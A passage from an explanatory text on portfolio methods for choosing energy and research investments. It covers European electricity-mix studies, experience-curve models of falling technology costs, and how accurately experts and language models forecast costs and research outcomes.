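| Wind | 1.0 | 2.8 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Cost, cents per kWh | 3.38 | 3.27 | 3.37 | 3.09 |

In the efficient mix that costs the same as in 2000, existing gas, coal and nuclear plants produce as much as before, and their shares fall only because total demand is higher. Oil almost disappears, and wind and new coal plants supply most of the growth. The standard deviation of this mix is a little over 3%. Further along the frontier, a mix of only gas and coal cuts the cost to about 2.7 cents but raises the standard deviation to 9%.

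The calculation supported more wind than Europe had, but a 7.9% limit, set by judgment outside the model, determined how much the study recommended. Wind stays at that limit over much of the frontier. Without that limit or the limits on existing plants, the efficient mix at the 2000 cost had 46% wind and 42% existing coal.

### The same method applied to 2020

Awerbuch and Spencer Yang updated the analysis in the European Investment Bank's *An efficient, sustainable and secure supply of energy for Europe* (2007). They added a carbon price of €35 per tonne, with a standard deviation of 26% estimated from only 18 months of trading. They also added €10 per megawatt-hour (MWh) to the cost of wind for fitting its variable output into the grid. They compared the official projection for 2020 with efficient mixes under two sets of limits, a loose one that they thought hard to achieve and a practical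 one that would need focused policies.

| Mix for 2020 | Cost, cents per kWh | Standard deviation | Wind | Nuclear | CO2, million tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official projection | 5.9 | 7.6% | 7% | 22% | 1,273 |
| Loose limits, same cost | 5.9 | 3.4% | 55% | 22% | 199 |
| Loose limits, same risk | 5.0 | 7.6% | 9% | 52% | 472 |
| Practical limits, same cost | 5.9 | 5.4% | 14% | 33% | 825 |
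| Practical limits, same risk | 5.3 | 7.6% | 12% | 33% | 725 |

Under the practical limits, Europe could have cut the standard deviation by more than a quarter at no extra cost, or saved about 0.6 cents per kWh, roughly €24 billion a year, at the same risk. Emissions fell in every case, although reducing them was not an objective of the calculation. The carbon price contributed a lot to this by raising the cost of electricity from a new coal plant from 3.3 to 5.8 cents.

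Nuclear power reached its upper limit in three of the four efficient mixes, so the estimate of its construction risk matters. Awerbuch and Yang used 23%, a World Bank figure for plants such as coal-fired stations, and acknowledged that many people thought the true risk was much higher. The Flamanville 3 reactor in France was meant to cost €3.3 billion and ended up costing about four times as much. If such overruns are common, the assumed expected cost is also too low, and errors in expected values usually do more damage than errors in variances or covariances.

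Wind supplied about 14% of the EU's electricity in 2020, twice the projected share and close to the practical mixes. Nuclear supplied about a quarter, well short of 33%. Subsidies, renewable-energy targets and falling costs explain wind's growth better than portfolio analysis does. Awerbuch complained in NS Energy's *Is gas really cheapest* that European policy makers had not effectively taken up portfolio ideas.

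### Peak demand and still weather

Both European studies divide up a year's total output, but a power system has to meet demand every hour. A mix that generates enough energy over the year can still fall short on a winter evening.

Suppose demand averages 100 gigawatts (GW) and peaks at 150 GW, and conventional plants run at 85% of capacity on average. A planner who looks only at total annual demand would build 118 GW of conventional plant, 32 GW too little for the peak. If wind provides 40% of the year's energy and turbines run at 30% of capacity on average, the same planner would build 133 GW of wind and only 71 GW of conventional plant. If the wind then drops to 10% of capacity at the peak, the system has 84 GW available and is 66 GW short.

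Covering the missing capacity costs money, and the cheapest way to cover a few hundred hours a year is often a plant that is cheap to build and expensive to run. Such a plant looks bad when plants are compared by average cost per kWh. A thesis by Sunderkoetter addresses this problem by combining mean-variance theory with capacity planning and peak-load pricing, which deal with the plants needed when demand is highest.

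Berger and colleagues assumed that new wind farms needed no extra back-up. They cited studies in which a wind share of 5% to 10% required little or no change in how the grid operated, so the assumption was reasonable for the mix with 7.9% wind but not for the one with 46%.

Awerbuch and Yang argued that yearly variation in wind is largely irrelevant to a continental portfolio, because wind farms far apart have nearly independent output and the weather is unrelated to fuel prices. This is a good argument about annual costs, but it does not cover a calm week over much of Europe. Their €10 charge came from estimates for wind shares of around 20%, and they warned that they had left out risks that might become significant above 20% to 30%. Their loose-limit mix was 55% wind. Doubling the charge to €20 at that share would add about 0.55 cents per kWh to the mix's cost, which would then no longer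 match the projection's. At the 14% wind share in the practical mix, the same increase would add only 0.14 cents.

### Correlations that did not last

Fuel prices have a history, but annual data provide few observations. The correlation of 0.48 between gas and coal came from 12 annual prices, so its standard 95% confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to above 0.8.

The correlation between fuel costs also depends on the years chosen. Berger and colleagues report a correlation between American gas and coal costs of 0.9 over 25 years, but −0.4 for 1990 to 1999. If two fuels are equally risky, splitting purchases evenly between them reduces the standard deviation by about 3% when the correlation is 0.9 and 45% when it is −0.4. In Europe, the correlation between coal and oil was 0.02 for 1994 to 2000 and 0.24 when the record started in 1989.

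The energy crisis of 2022 was a much harsher test. After Russia cut gas deliveries, European wholesale gas prices averaged more than ten times their 2020 level, and international coal prices rose more than fivefold. Awerbuch and Yang had put the standard deviation of gas costs at 19% a year. They used average import prices, which vary less than wholesale prices, but 2022 was still worse than an ordinary bad year after any plausible adjustment for this difference. Holding both coal and gas gave little protection because their prices rose together.

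Sources without fuel costs protected against the price rise, as the studies had predicted. But drought reduced hydroelectric output that year, and corrosion problems helped push French nuclear output to its lowest level in over thirty years. For nuclear power, the models include risks in the price of uranium and the cost of building and maintaining reactors, but not common causes of failure, such as a defect that shuts down many reactors of similar design at once.

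### Why a gas plant can be safe for its owner

The European studies take the point of view of society, which wants cheap electricity at a stable cost. A private generating company wants stable profits, which depend on the prices of both electricity and fuel. Roques and colleagues repeated the analysis from a company's point of view, using British prices from 2001 to 2005.

One study simulated the lifetime profit of a gas, coal or nuclear plant 100,000 times, with random prices for fuel, carbon and electricity, and used the results to find the best portfolios. Electricity and gas prices had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.56 for electricity and coal. When gas becomes expensive, a gas plant's costs rise, but so does the price of the electricity it sells.

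Their inputs allow a rough calculation of the effect. The margin is the price of a MWh minus the cost of the fuel used to produce it. In the table, carbon prices are excluded and the nuclear fuel price is assumed to be independent of the electricity price.

| Plant | Average fuel cost, £ per MWh | Standard deviation of margin at market prices | Standard deviation of margin at a fixed electricity price |
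|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 23.1 | 4.9 | 7.0 |
| Coal | 11.2 | 8.3 | 5.2 |
| Nuclear | 3.6 | 10.1 | 1.0 |

At market prices, the gas plant is the safest of the three for its owner and the nuclear plant is the riskiest. A fixed electricity price reverses the order. Likewise, in the full simulation, portfolios of gas plants alone were more attractive than mixed ones when there were no long-term contracts, which fits the fact that most new British plants of the previous decade burned gas. With a long-term contract at a fixed price, the best portfolios included coal, nuclear or both. The published version, *Fuel mix diversification incentives in liberalized electricity markets*, finds that cheaper capital can also favour such portfolios.

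Customers bear the risk that the gas plant's owner avoids, because they pay more for electricity whenever gas is expensive. Each new gas plant ties the electricity price more closely to the gas price, which also reduces the financial risk of the company's other gas plants. Roques and colleagues therefore doubted that the market would produce as diverse a mix of power sources as society would want. In principle, customers could protect themselves by buying shares in a nuclear company, whose profits rise with the electricity price, but few households invest this way.

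Adams and Jamasb used a similar approach with British prices from 2009 to 2013 and added wind. Gas, nuclear and wind together gave the best return for the risk, while coal raised the risk and lowered the return. A private investor therefore had a reason to diversify in this later period, though not into coal. Long-term contracts reduced returns in their model, so whether one is worthwhile for an investor depends heavily on the price it fixes. They noted that properly testing such contracts for renewable generators would mean including uncertain output and operating costs.

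### Measuring diversity directly

Andrew Stirling, an energy policy researcher, rejected the whole approach. In a 1994 work that Berger and colleagues summarize, he distinguished between risk, where the planner can assign probabilities to the possible outcomes; uncertainty, where there is no basis for probabilities; and ignorance, where the planner doesn't know what many of the outcomes are. He argued that ignorance dominates real decisions about electricity. In later correspondence he added that wars, terrorism, engineering faults and new regulations are major reasons to diversify, and that an analysis based on fuel prices leaves them out.

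Stirling proposed measuring the diversity of the mix itself with the Shannon-Wiener index:

D = −(p₁ ln p₁ + ... + p_N ln p_N)

where each p is one source's share. The index is zero if a single source supplies everything and highest if all the sources have equal shares. Raising e to the power D gives the number of equally used sources that would be just as diverse.

In Berger and colleagues' results, the official projection for 2010 had almost the same expected cost and standard deviation as a system running entirely on existing coal plants, so a planner who looked only at those two numbers would have no reason to prefer either. Stirling's index adds a measure of diversity, equivalent to 3.8 equally used fuels for the projection and only one for the coal system. A strike, an embargo or a new pollution rule could cripple the coal system because it depends on a single fuel.

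Berger and colleagues replied that past price movements already reflect many surprises, including wars and decisions by oil exporters, and that similar events will recur even if those exact ones do not. They accepted that radical change could still break the historical pattern, but chose to focus on what they could express in probabilities. Their reply is more convincing for price shocks than for physical failures, which may not affect fuel prices until they happen.

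The index ignores cost and treats coal and gas as no more alike than gas and wind, even though coal and gas prices rose together in 2022. The score also depends on how the planner classifies power sources. Counting old and new gas plants as separate sources raises the projection's score from 3.8 to 4.9, although the power stations are the same.

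## Technologies that get cheaper the more is invested in them

The European electricity studies gave each technology a fixed expected cost, regardless of its share of the mix. That is reasonable for coal or gas. But *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) documents that the costs of solar panels, wind turbines and batteries fell by roughly 10% a year for decades while their use grew rapidly. If building more of a technology makes it cheaper, a planner has a reason to concentrate investment on one technology, which works against the usual reason to diversify.

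*Wright meets Markowitz*, by Rupert Way, François Lafond, Fabrizio Lillo, Valentyn Panchenko and Doyne Farmer, combines both reasons in one model. Its main finding is that two very different portfolios can both be good while the ones in between are worse, so a tiny change in an input can move most of the budget from one technology to the other.

### Wright's law with a random shock

In a 1936 study of aircraft production, Wright found that unit cost falls by a constant percentage every time cumulative production doubles. This relationship is called Wright's law, or the experience curve. The model adds a random shock:

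c₁ = c₀ × (z₀ / (z₀ + q))^a × e^noise

Here c₀ is the cost of one unit today, c₁ is its cost in the coming period, z₀ is the number of units produced so far, and q is the number the planner will produce in the period. The exponent a measures how fast the cost falls as production accumulates. The noise is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the technology's volatility. Each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by a fraction 1 − 2^(−a), called the learning rate, which is 29% for a = 0.5. Most of the learning rates that Dutton and Thomas collected in 1984 were between 5% and 40%, which corresponds to a between about 0.07 and 0.7.

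The planner has to supply exactly K units from two technologies, A and B, that do the same job equally well. The aim is to minimize

expected total cost + λ × variance of total cost

This is the standard objective with a cost in place of a return. If m is the expected spending on one technology, then

m = q × c₀ × (z₀ / (z₀ + q))^a × e^(σ²/2)

variance of that spending = m² × (e^(σ²) − 1)

The factor e^(σ²/2) appears because doubling the cost adds more than halving it saves. A more volatile technology is therefore more expensive on average as well as riskier. The shocks to A and B are independent, so the two variances add.

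### Two good plans with worse ones between them

In the base case, both technologies have an initial experience of 1 and an initial cost of 2, and demand is 2. A has an exponent of 0.5 and a volatility of 1.0. B has a volatility of 1.1, and its exponent varies. With an exponent of 0.71, B learns faster than A, but its higher volatility makes it less predictable.

Consider a plan with 80% A, which means 1.6 units of A and 0.4 of B. Expected spending is

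A: 1.6 × 2 × (1/2.6)^0.5 × e^0.5 = 3.27

B: 0.4 × 2 × (1/1.4)^0.71 × e^0.605 = 1.15

The expected total is 4.43 and the variance is 3.27² × 1.718 + 1.15² × 2.353 = 21.5. With λ = 0.25, the objective is 4.43 + 0.25 × 21.5 = 9.81.

Moving to 60% A reduces the variance to 21.0, which is worth 0.13 to this planner. But the expected cost rises by 0.17, because there is now less experience with A and still not enough with B to make up for it, so the more balanced plan is worse. The table gives the objective for other mixes, with lower values being better.

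| Share of A | Expected cost | Variance | Objective, λ = 0.25 | Objective, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.36 | 26.5 | 9.99 | 29.9 |
| 20% | 4.09 | 22.9 | 9.82 | 27.0 |
| 40% | 4.48 | 21.5 | 9.85 | 26.0 |
| 60% | 4.60 | 21.0 | 9.85 | 25.6 |
| 80% | 4.43 | 21.5 | 9.81 | 26.0 |
| 100% | 3.81 | 24.9 | 10.04 | 28.7 |

All three of the model's regimes appear here. A planner with λ = 0 considers only expected cost and builds only B. One technology can also dominate at higher λ if it is much better than the other. At λ = 1 there is a single best mix, about 60% A. At λ = 0.25 the objective has two local minima, near 20% and 80% A.

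If B's exponent rises from 0.71 to 0.72, so that each doubling cuts its cost by 39.3% instead of 38.9%, the best share of A drops from about 80% to about 16%. Both low points existed before the change, but the one on B's side is now the lower of the two. A mix in the middle is never the best. In the standard model, the best mix of two uncorrelated assets moves smoothly as the inputs change, as long as λ is above zero. Here, a planner who has measured B's exponent as 0.70, give or take 0.02, knows that the split should be roughly 80:20 but not which technology should get the larger share.

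Despite the flip, a small error in the exponent makes the planner's objective only slightly worse. A planner who builds 80% A when the exponent is really 0.72 gets an objective of 9.80 instead of 9.69, about 1% worse. Large errors do more harm. A planner who believes the exponent is 0.8 builds only B, and if it is really 0.6, the objective is 12.2 instead of 9.9.

These figures illustrate a mechanism and don't describe any real pair of technologies. A volatility of 1.0 means that a shock of one standard deviation multiplies the cost by 2.7. An exponent of 0.71 is slightly higher than most measured values.

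Learning can also split the efficient frontier into two pieces. With an exponent of 0.65 for B, one piece consists mainly of mixes that are mostly A, and the other is B alone. As risk aversion rises past about 0.04, the best portfolio jumps from all B to all A.

### When the ordinary result returns

New production substantially changes a technology's cost only if it is large compared with past production. In the base case, putting all the demand into A triples its experience and cuts its cost by 42%. If A's initial experience were 100, the same production would cut its cost by 1%. With the original experience of 1 but demand of only 0.1, the cut would be under 5%. In these last two cases, the cost hardly depends on the planner's choice, and the objective is close to Markowitz's, with a single best mix.

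Whether a technology can be treated like a share therefore depends on how much the buyer spends relative to past spending. A small funder entering a field where others have already spent heavily can use the standard model, but a government about to triple all past spending can't.

Positively correlated shocks strengthen the case for concentration, as they do for shares. If the shocks to A and B in the example have a correlation of 0.5, for instance because both use the same components, the 80:20 mix scores 11.2, while B alone still scores 9.99 and becomes the best choice. Negative correlation has the opposite effect. With B's exponent at 0.7, *Wright meets Markowitz* finds that a correlation of −0.1 is enough to leave a single best mix.

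### Lock-in and the discount rate

Economists call it lock-in when a technology stays dominant because of the experience people have already accumulated with it. In a 1989 model by Brian Arthur, an inferior technology that gains an early lead by chance can keep it forever. Robin Cowan showed in 1991 that this can happen even when a central planner chooses optimally between two technologies of unknown merit. The planner eventually settles on one, and early bad luck can make it the wrong one.

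*Wright meets Markowitz* relates lock-in to market size. A planner is locked in if investing in the technology whose costs fall faster with investment isn't worthwhile now but would be if demand were higher. With an exponent of 0.65 for B and λ = 0.25, the best plan is mostly A until demand reaches about 4, then switches abruptly to mostly B. When demand is above 10, the best plan is nearly all B at any level of risk aversion.

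A second example is closer to real competition between an old technology, A, and a new one, B. A costs 1, has an initial experience of 100, and its cost falls slowly with experience (a = 0.15). B costs 2, has an initial experience of 1, and its cost falls somewhat faster (a = 0.2). Both have a volatility of 0.1. Even a highly risk-averse planner gives B no share unless demand is at least 20 times B's initial experience. For a planner with no risk aversion, the threshold is about 40 times.

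The two-period version requires 30 units in each period and discounts second-period costs by a factor of e^(−r). The table compares two plans for a planner with no risk aversion and leaves out the shocks, which raise each expected cost by 1% or less.

| Plan | First-period cost | Second-period cost | Discounted total, r = 0.1 | Discounted total, r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A in both periods | 28.84 | 27.96 | 54.14 | 39.13 |
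| B in both periods | 30.19 | 26.37 | 54.05 | 39.89 |

Building B costs 1.35 more at first and saves 1.59 later, so it is worthwhile only if r is below about 0.17. Since a period represents 30 to 40 years, r = 0.17 corresponds to a discount rate of about 0.5% a year, and r = 1 to about 3%. The planner therefore stays with A at ordinary discount rates.

Risk aversion complicates the timing because a shock in the first period carries over into the second. Relying on the same technology in both periods compounds the risk, and a planner can diversify by switching. With λ = 0.5 and r = 0.1, the best plan builds only B at first and then supplies about 23 of the 30 units from A. With r = 1, it builds only A and then only B. At λ = 3, many different plans are almost equally good.

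In all of these cases the planner fixes the plan for both periods at the start. A real planner could build some B, see how far its cost falls, and then decide. The model leaves out the value of that information, so it may undervalue a modest early investment in B. But changing course can be very expensive once factories and networks exist, so a fixed plan is more realistic than it sounds.

Gans and Gius (2026), in *More Paths or More Contrast?*, study learning from experiments that provide information but don't reduce costs. If several research paths are subject to a common uncertainty about whether any of them can work, testing more of them partly repeats the same test. Under some conditions, the best programme tests exactly two sharply contrasting paths, rather than one path in depth or a broader portfolio.

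### Spillovers and unknown learning rates

*Wright meets Markowitz* acknowledges that its model omits much of what a real planner would face. The model has only two technologies, and adding more would probably create many local optima, which are plans that beat similar plans but may not be the best overall. Behrens, Zeyen and colleagues (2024), in *Reviewing the complexity of endogenous technological learning for energy system modeling*, describe how learning can cause optimization routines to settle on such plans in full-scale energy models. The two technologies are also perfect substitutes that the planner can mix in any proportion, which rules out all-or-nothing choices.

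The model also assumes that experience with A does not lower the cost of B. If instead every unit of either technology counts fully as experience for both, starting from a combined experience of 2, their costs fall by the same amounts however the planner splits production, and the problem becomes the ordinary Markowitz one again. In the example with an exponent of 0.71 and λ = 0.25, a single optimum at about 55% A replaces the two rival optima. The case for concentration therefore depends on knowledge from one technology not carrying over to the other.

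Planners often don't know how far investment will lower a technology's price. In *The structure of technological learning*, Atouife and Jenkins (2026) examine the two main kinds of electrolyser, machines that use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. Alkaline electrolysers have a long industrial history. PEM electrolysers need platinum and iridium and have a largely separate supply chain. Atouife and Jenkins calculate what it would take to cut the price of a PEM stack, the core of the machine, from $600 to $300 per kilowatt.

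| Assumption about learning | Initial experience | Cumulative investment needed |
|---|---|---|
| PEM learns from all electrolysers | About 24 gigawatts | About $60 billion |
| PEM learns only from PEM | About 1 gigawatt | About $3 billion |

Each doubling cuts the cost by 20% in both rows, so halving the cost takes about 3.1 doublings, or 8.6 times the initial experience. Reaching that multiple requires far less new capacity when starting from 1 gigawatt than from 24, so the analyst's choice of what counts as one technology changes the total spending required twentyfold. Atouife and Jenkins, who don't optimize a portfolio, identify separate learning as the right assumption for asking whether to concentrate on one variant, provided that the variants differ in materials and manufacturing.

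The model also assumes that the planner knows the exponents and volatilities. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested Wright's law with random shocks on 51 products and technologies, typically estimating the learning rate from five year-to-year changes. If experience grows steadily, the expected squared error of a forecast of log cost is

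σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past changes. The first term comes from future shocks and the second from error in the estimated rate. For a forecast 20 years ahead with m = 5, the terms are 20 and 80, so four-fifths of the expected squared error comes from not knowing the learning rate. A portfolio calculation that treats the rate as known omits most of the uncertainty.

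A more basic doubt is whether production causes costs to fall. If cumulative production grows by a constant percentage each year, Wright's law makes the same predictions as a rule that costs fall by a fixed percentage a year regardless of production. Lafond and colleagues found that the two forecast about equally well, because production of most technologies grows this way. Falling costs may also cause production to rise, since cheaper products sell more.

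The distinction often matters little to a forecaster, but it is crucial to a planner, because concentrating investment on a technology to make it cheaper only works if production lowers its cost. Under the fixed-percentage rule, it is often better to wait. *Optimising for the long game* (2025) describes how energy planning models in which costs fall for outside reasons may postpone investment until the technology improves, without representing what would cause the improvement.

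### From optimal mixes to comparing scenarios

After this two-technology model, Way and colleagues studied the world energy system. They specified three paths to 2070 in advance instead of looking for an optimal portfolio. They used Wright's law with shocks to forecast the costs of solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers, and simulated the total cost of each path many times. They avoided the usual approach, in which costs determine deployment and deployment then determines costs, because small errors can grow quickly in that loop.

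They also objected to the limits that modellers impose to keep these calculations plausible, such as a maximum growth rate or a minimum price for solar power. These limits can determine the answer, as the 7.9% cap on wind did in the 2003 European study. Earlier models produced 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year, and all were below 6%. The cost actually fell by 15% a year.

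The fast transition away from fossil fuels had about an 80% chance of costing less than no transition. It was expected to save roughly $5 trillion to $15 trillion, depending on the discount rate, but its total cost was more uncertain. A slower transition saved less because high spending on fossil fuels continued for decades.

This is good evidence that one concentrated bet beats carrying on as before, but not that it is the best available portfolio. Way and colleagues expect that cheaper paths exist. They also acknowledge that experience doesn't directly cause costs to fall, and treat it as a measurable stand-in for effort and research. They reached similar conclusions when they repeated the analysis with costs that fall over time regardless of deployment. However, each simulation follows a fixed plan. A real government would switch to something else if solar power turned out expensive, so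 the simulations probably overstate how bad the worst outcomes of the fast transition would be.

The 2022 forecasts took deployment as given. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) forecasts deployment itself, using the growth of 120 mature technologies from canals to mobile phones. Its central forecasts are typically accurate to within a factor of two, even decades ahead, but that is still a wide margin for this kind of portfolio choice. In the two-technology example with an exponent of 0.65, raising demand from 2 to slightly more than 4 moves the best plan from mostly A to mostly B. For solar power in 2050, the paper's 90% interval runs from 18,000 to 290,000 terawatt-hours a year.

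## Asking experts for success probabilities and correlations

Forecasts based on Wright's law need several years of cost and production data. Most research projects have no such data, so planners use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists. It can supply every input a portfolio model needs, but tests against later results show that experts are often overconfident about single projects. Researchers have done much less to test how well experts judge whether projects will succeed or fail together.

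### From a question to a distribution

Around 2010, teams at the University of Massachusetts (UMass), Harvard and FEEM, an Italian research foundation, asked specialists how public research funding would change the cost of low-carbon energy. In *Future Costs of Key Low-Carbon Energy Technologies*, Baker, Bosetti and colleagues (2015) combined the results of 165 completed surveys from 114 to 119 people. The number of people is a range because the surveys were anonymous, so the researchers could not be sure how many people had answered more than one. The surveys covered solar power, nuclear power, biofuels, electricity from biomass, and carbon capture.

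An elicitation begins with an outcome that somebody could later check. "The cost of solar power in 2030" is too vague, because it depends on how much sun the panels get and what the rest of the installation costs. FEEM asked for the cost per kilowatt-hour, while UMass asked for the panel's manufacturing cost, efficiency and lifetime. Baker and colleagues had to convert one into the other. A panel price of $0.75 per watt became 17 or 28 cents per kilowatt-hour, depending on which team's assumption about the remaining equipment they used. UMass had also asked about 2050 instead of 2030. Adjusting its estimates to 2030 raised its solar costs by 83% and its nuclear costs by only 4.5%, because solar costs were falling faster.

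The question must also state the funding, because a portfolio model needs an estimate of what a project would achieve at each budget it might receive. The three teams chose very different funding levels for solar power.

| Solar research funding, $ million a year | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMass | 25 | 140 | not asked |
| FEEM | 171 | 257 | 342 |
| Harvard | 205 | 409 | 4,091 |

To set funding levels, UMass worked out how many laboratories could usefully do the research, FEEM started from current European spending, and Harvard started from the budget its experts recommended. Baker and colleagues suspected that experts paid little attention to the dollar amounts and would have answered much the same whether funding rose from $20 million to $40 million or from $200 million to $400 million. They therefore compared the teams' low, middle and high funding levels without matching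 the dollar amounts.

RFF, an American research institute, treats about six experts as a working minimum and sees diminishing returns beyond 20. Their backgrounds also matter. UMass excluded people from industry because it wanted to know about radical breakthroughs by 2050, while the other two teams included them. FEEM's experts were mainly European and the others' American.

All three teams warned their experts about overconfidence before asking for numbers. UMass interviewers asked for evidence against each answer and challenged probabilities close to 0 or 1. Harvard provided a short tutorial and later showed the experts everyone's answers so they could revise their own. FEEM asked the same question in several ways and compared the answers. Its average interview took more than three and a half hours.

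FEEM and Harvard then asked for three percentiles of each quantity: a value with a 10% chance that the truth lies below it, a value with a 50% chance, and one with a 90% chance. People find this easier than stating a variance, and the analyst can calculate the variance afterwards. Werner, Bedford and colleagues (2017), in *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling*, give a standard approximation that uses the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles:

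mean = 0.63 × x₅₀ + 0.185 × (x₅ + x₉₅)

standard deviation ≈ (x₉₅ − x₅) / 3.25

If an expert's percentiles for a cost are 10, 16 and 30 cents, the mean is 17.5 cents and the standard deviation about 6.2 cents. The mean is above the median because the expert thinks a very high cost is more likely than a very low one. A project that can only succeed or fail is simpler, since its probability of success and its payoff determine both the mean and the variance.

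The last step is to combine the answers. Baker and colleagues gave every expert in a team equal weight and averaged their distributions. The variance of the result has two parts:

combined variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of their means

Suppose two experts expect costs of 10 and 20 cents, each with a standard deviation of 2. The combined mean is 15 and the combined variance is 4 + 25 = 29, so the standard deviation is 5.4. Most of the uncertainty comes from the disagreement between the experts, which neither expert's standard deviation includes.

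The analyst can instead weight experts by performance. This means adding test questions whose answers the analyst knows but the experts don't, and giving more weight to experts whose ranges contain the true answer about as often as they should. The test questions must be similar enough to the real ones to measure the relevant skill, and such questions are hard to find for a new field of research. Equal weighting doesn't require test questions, and Baker and colleagues note that simple averages usually do almost as well as much more complex statistical methods.

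### How widely the energy experts disagreed

Seven Harvard experts estimated the cost of solar electricity in 2030 under low funding, and many of their distributions overlapped barely or not at all. If two distributions don't overlap, at least one of the experts is overconfident. In most of the FEEM and Harvard surveys, disagreement between experts contributed more than half of the combined variance. Baker and colleagues cite earlier research in which 20% to 45% of true values fell outside ranges that experts had been 98% sure of.

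The teams disagreed even more about where extra money would help. The table ranks the technologies by the largest improvement in each team's median forecast when funding increased.

| Rank | FEEM | Harvard | UMass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Solar | Carbon capture | Nuclear |
| 2 | Biofuels | Biomass electricity | Carbon capture |
| 3 | Nuclear | Solar | Biomass electricity |
| 4 | Biomass electricity | Biofuels | Biofuels |
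| 5 | not asked | Nuclear | Solar |

Nuclear power and solar each come first in one ranking and last in another, partly because the surveys asked different questions. UMass's middle budget for nuclear research was 12 times its low budget, while Harvard's was only twice its low budget, so UMass experts were considering a much larger change. But a government that had commissioned only one of these surveys would have seen a clear ranking and no sign that another competent team would reverse it.

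Nearly all the experts agreed that each extra dollar brings a smaller improvement than the one before. This favours spreading money even if the planner is indifferent to risk.

### Cost forecasts against later costs

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compares experts' forecasts of 2019 costs for six energy technologies with the actual costs and with forecasts from four statistical models. The models used only data available when each forecast began. The models' ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' medians were closer to it for five of the six technologies. Experts also gave narrower ranges than the models for most costs in 2030, although their record did not justify more confidence.

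Both methods were too pessimistic. Median forecasts were above the actual 2019 cost for five of six technologies, according to CMCC's press release about the work, *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*. Solar power is the clearest case. By 2013 Chinese panels cost about $0.75 per watt. At that price, and with cheap installation, solar electricity would cost about 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly the median cost that the three teams' experts had forecast for 2030 under low research funding.

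Meng and colleagues' test is small, covering six technologies over at most ten years, and they don't claim that models always do better. The six results also aren't independent evidence, because the errors were related. Policies that supported clean energy probably made several technologies cheaper at once. This matters for portfolio models too, because if experts misjudge a whole field, their errors don't cancel out when a planner spreads money across it.

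Models that extrapolate from past costs can't be applied to a technology with no cost history. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a compromise by Sievert and colleagues (2024), who asked experts to rate how complex a technology's parts were and how much each installation had to be customized, then used learning rates from existing technologies with similar ratings. Their projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100% for three older technologies. Wide ranges overlap easily, so this is weaker evidence than a forecast made in advance. The method's advantage is that experts judge features they can observe.

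### Forecasts of research results

Clinical trials provide a larger test because each one has a stated aim and a public record. For *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (2022), Benjamin, Hey and colleagues asked the leaders of 4,443 newly registered trials for forecasts and received them from 740. They graded the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

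| Event | Trials with a known outcome | Average forecast | Actual frequency | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistically significant main result | 104 | 59.6% | 43.3% | 0.25 |
| Recruited the planned number of patients | 281 | 78.8% | 42.7% | 0.38 |
| Finished on time | 536 | 72.2% | 13.4% | 0.52 |

The investigators did no better on the main result than someone who always said 50%. They did much worse on recruitment and timing. In a larger set of completed trials, 27% had finished on time, still far below the forecasts. Only one investigator in six replied, so the others may have forecast better or worse.

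The investigators' forecasts of the main result were still somewhat useful for ranking trials. If we pick one trial that succeeded and one that did not, the successful trial had the higher forecast about 76% of the time. But the probabilities were too high and too extreme. A planner can correct this by keeping the order and pulling the numbers towards the success rate of similar past projects, as in the shrinkage formula. The deadline forecasts ranked trials only slightly better than random guessing, at 55% against 50%.

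Training may not make experts' forecasts more accurate. *The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results* describes a randomized experiment in which 148 cancer experts made 1,217 forecasts about 25 trials. Those who received feedback training scored 0.21 and the others 0.22, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

AI systems are a newer source of forecasts. In mid-2025, *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* reported that leading models, including OpenAI's o3, were no better than random guessing at picking which of two AI research ideas would work better. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, found considerable skill at a related task. They had AI models propose 288 changes to machine-learning programs, asked five models to predict each score in advance,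 and ran the experiments. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the direction of the change correctly for 82% of ideas, and its predictions had an R² of 0.49 with the results, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. If outcomes follow a normal distribution, choosing the idea it rates highest achieves, on average, about 70% of the gain from choosing the best one. The models also showed no tendency to favour their own ideas, which is useful to a funder who would otherwise rely on applicants' estimates of their own projects.

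Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes, because a true change of two standard deviations went with a prediction of only about 1.2 from the best model, Opus 5.5. But a planner has the prediction and needs to estimate the outcome. The slope of the outcome on the prediction can be calculated from the published figures as R² divided by the slope of the prediction on the outcome. This gives 0.49/0.61, or 0.80, for Opus 5.5 and 0.13/0.21, or 0.62, for Kimi K3, the weakest model. A planner should therefore shrink these forecasts too, since each extra unit of predicted gain brought only about 0.8 or 0.6 units of actual gain.

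The test was also easier in one respect than choosing among real proposals, because Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the ideas to make the score worse, while applicants for research funding all expect to improve something.

*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) used more than 2,600 results from nine AI research settings and found that giving language models knowledge from earlier experiments raised the rank correlation between their predictions and the results by 0.27. This could help more than switching to a different model. A funder that keeps good records of its projects could therefore improve its later forecasts.

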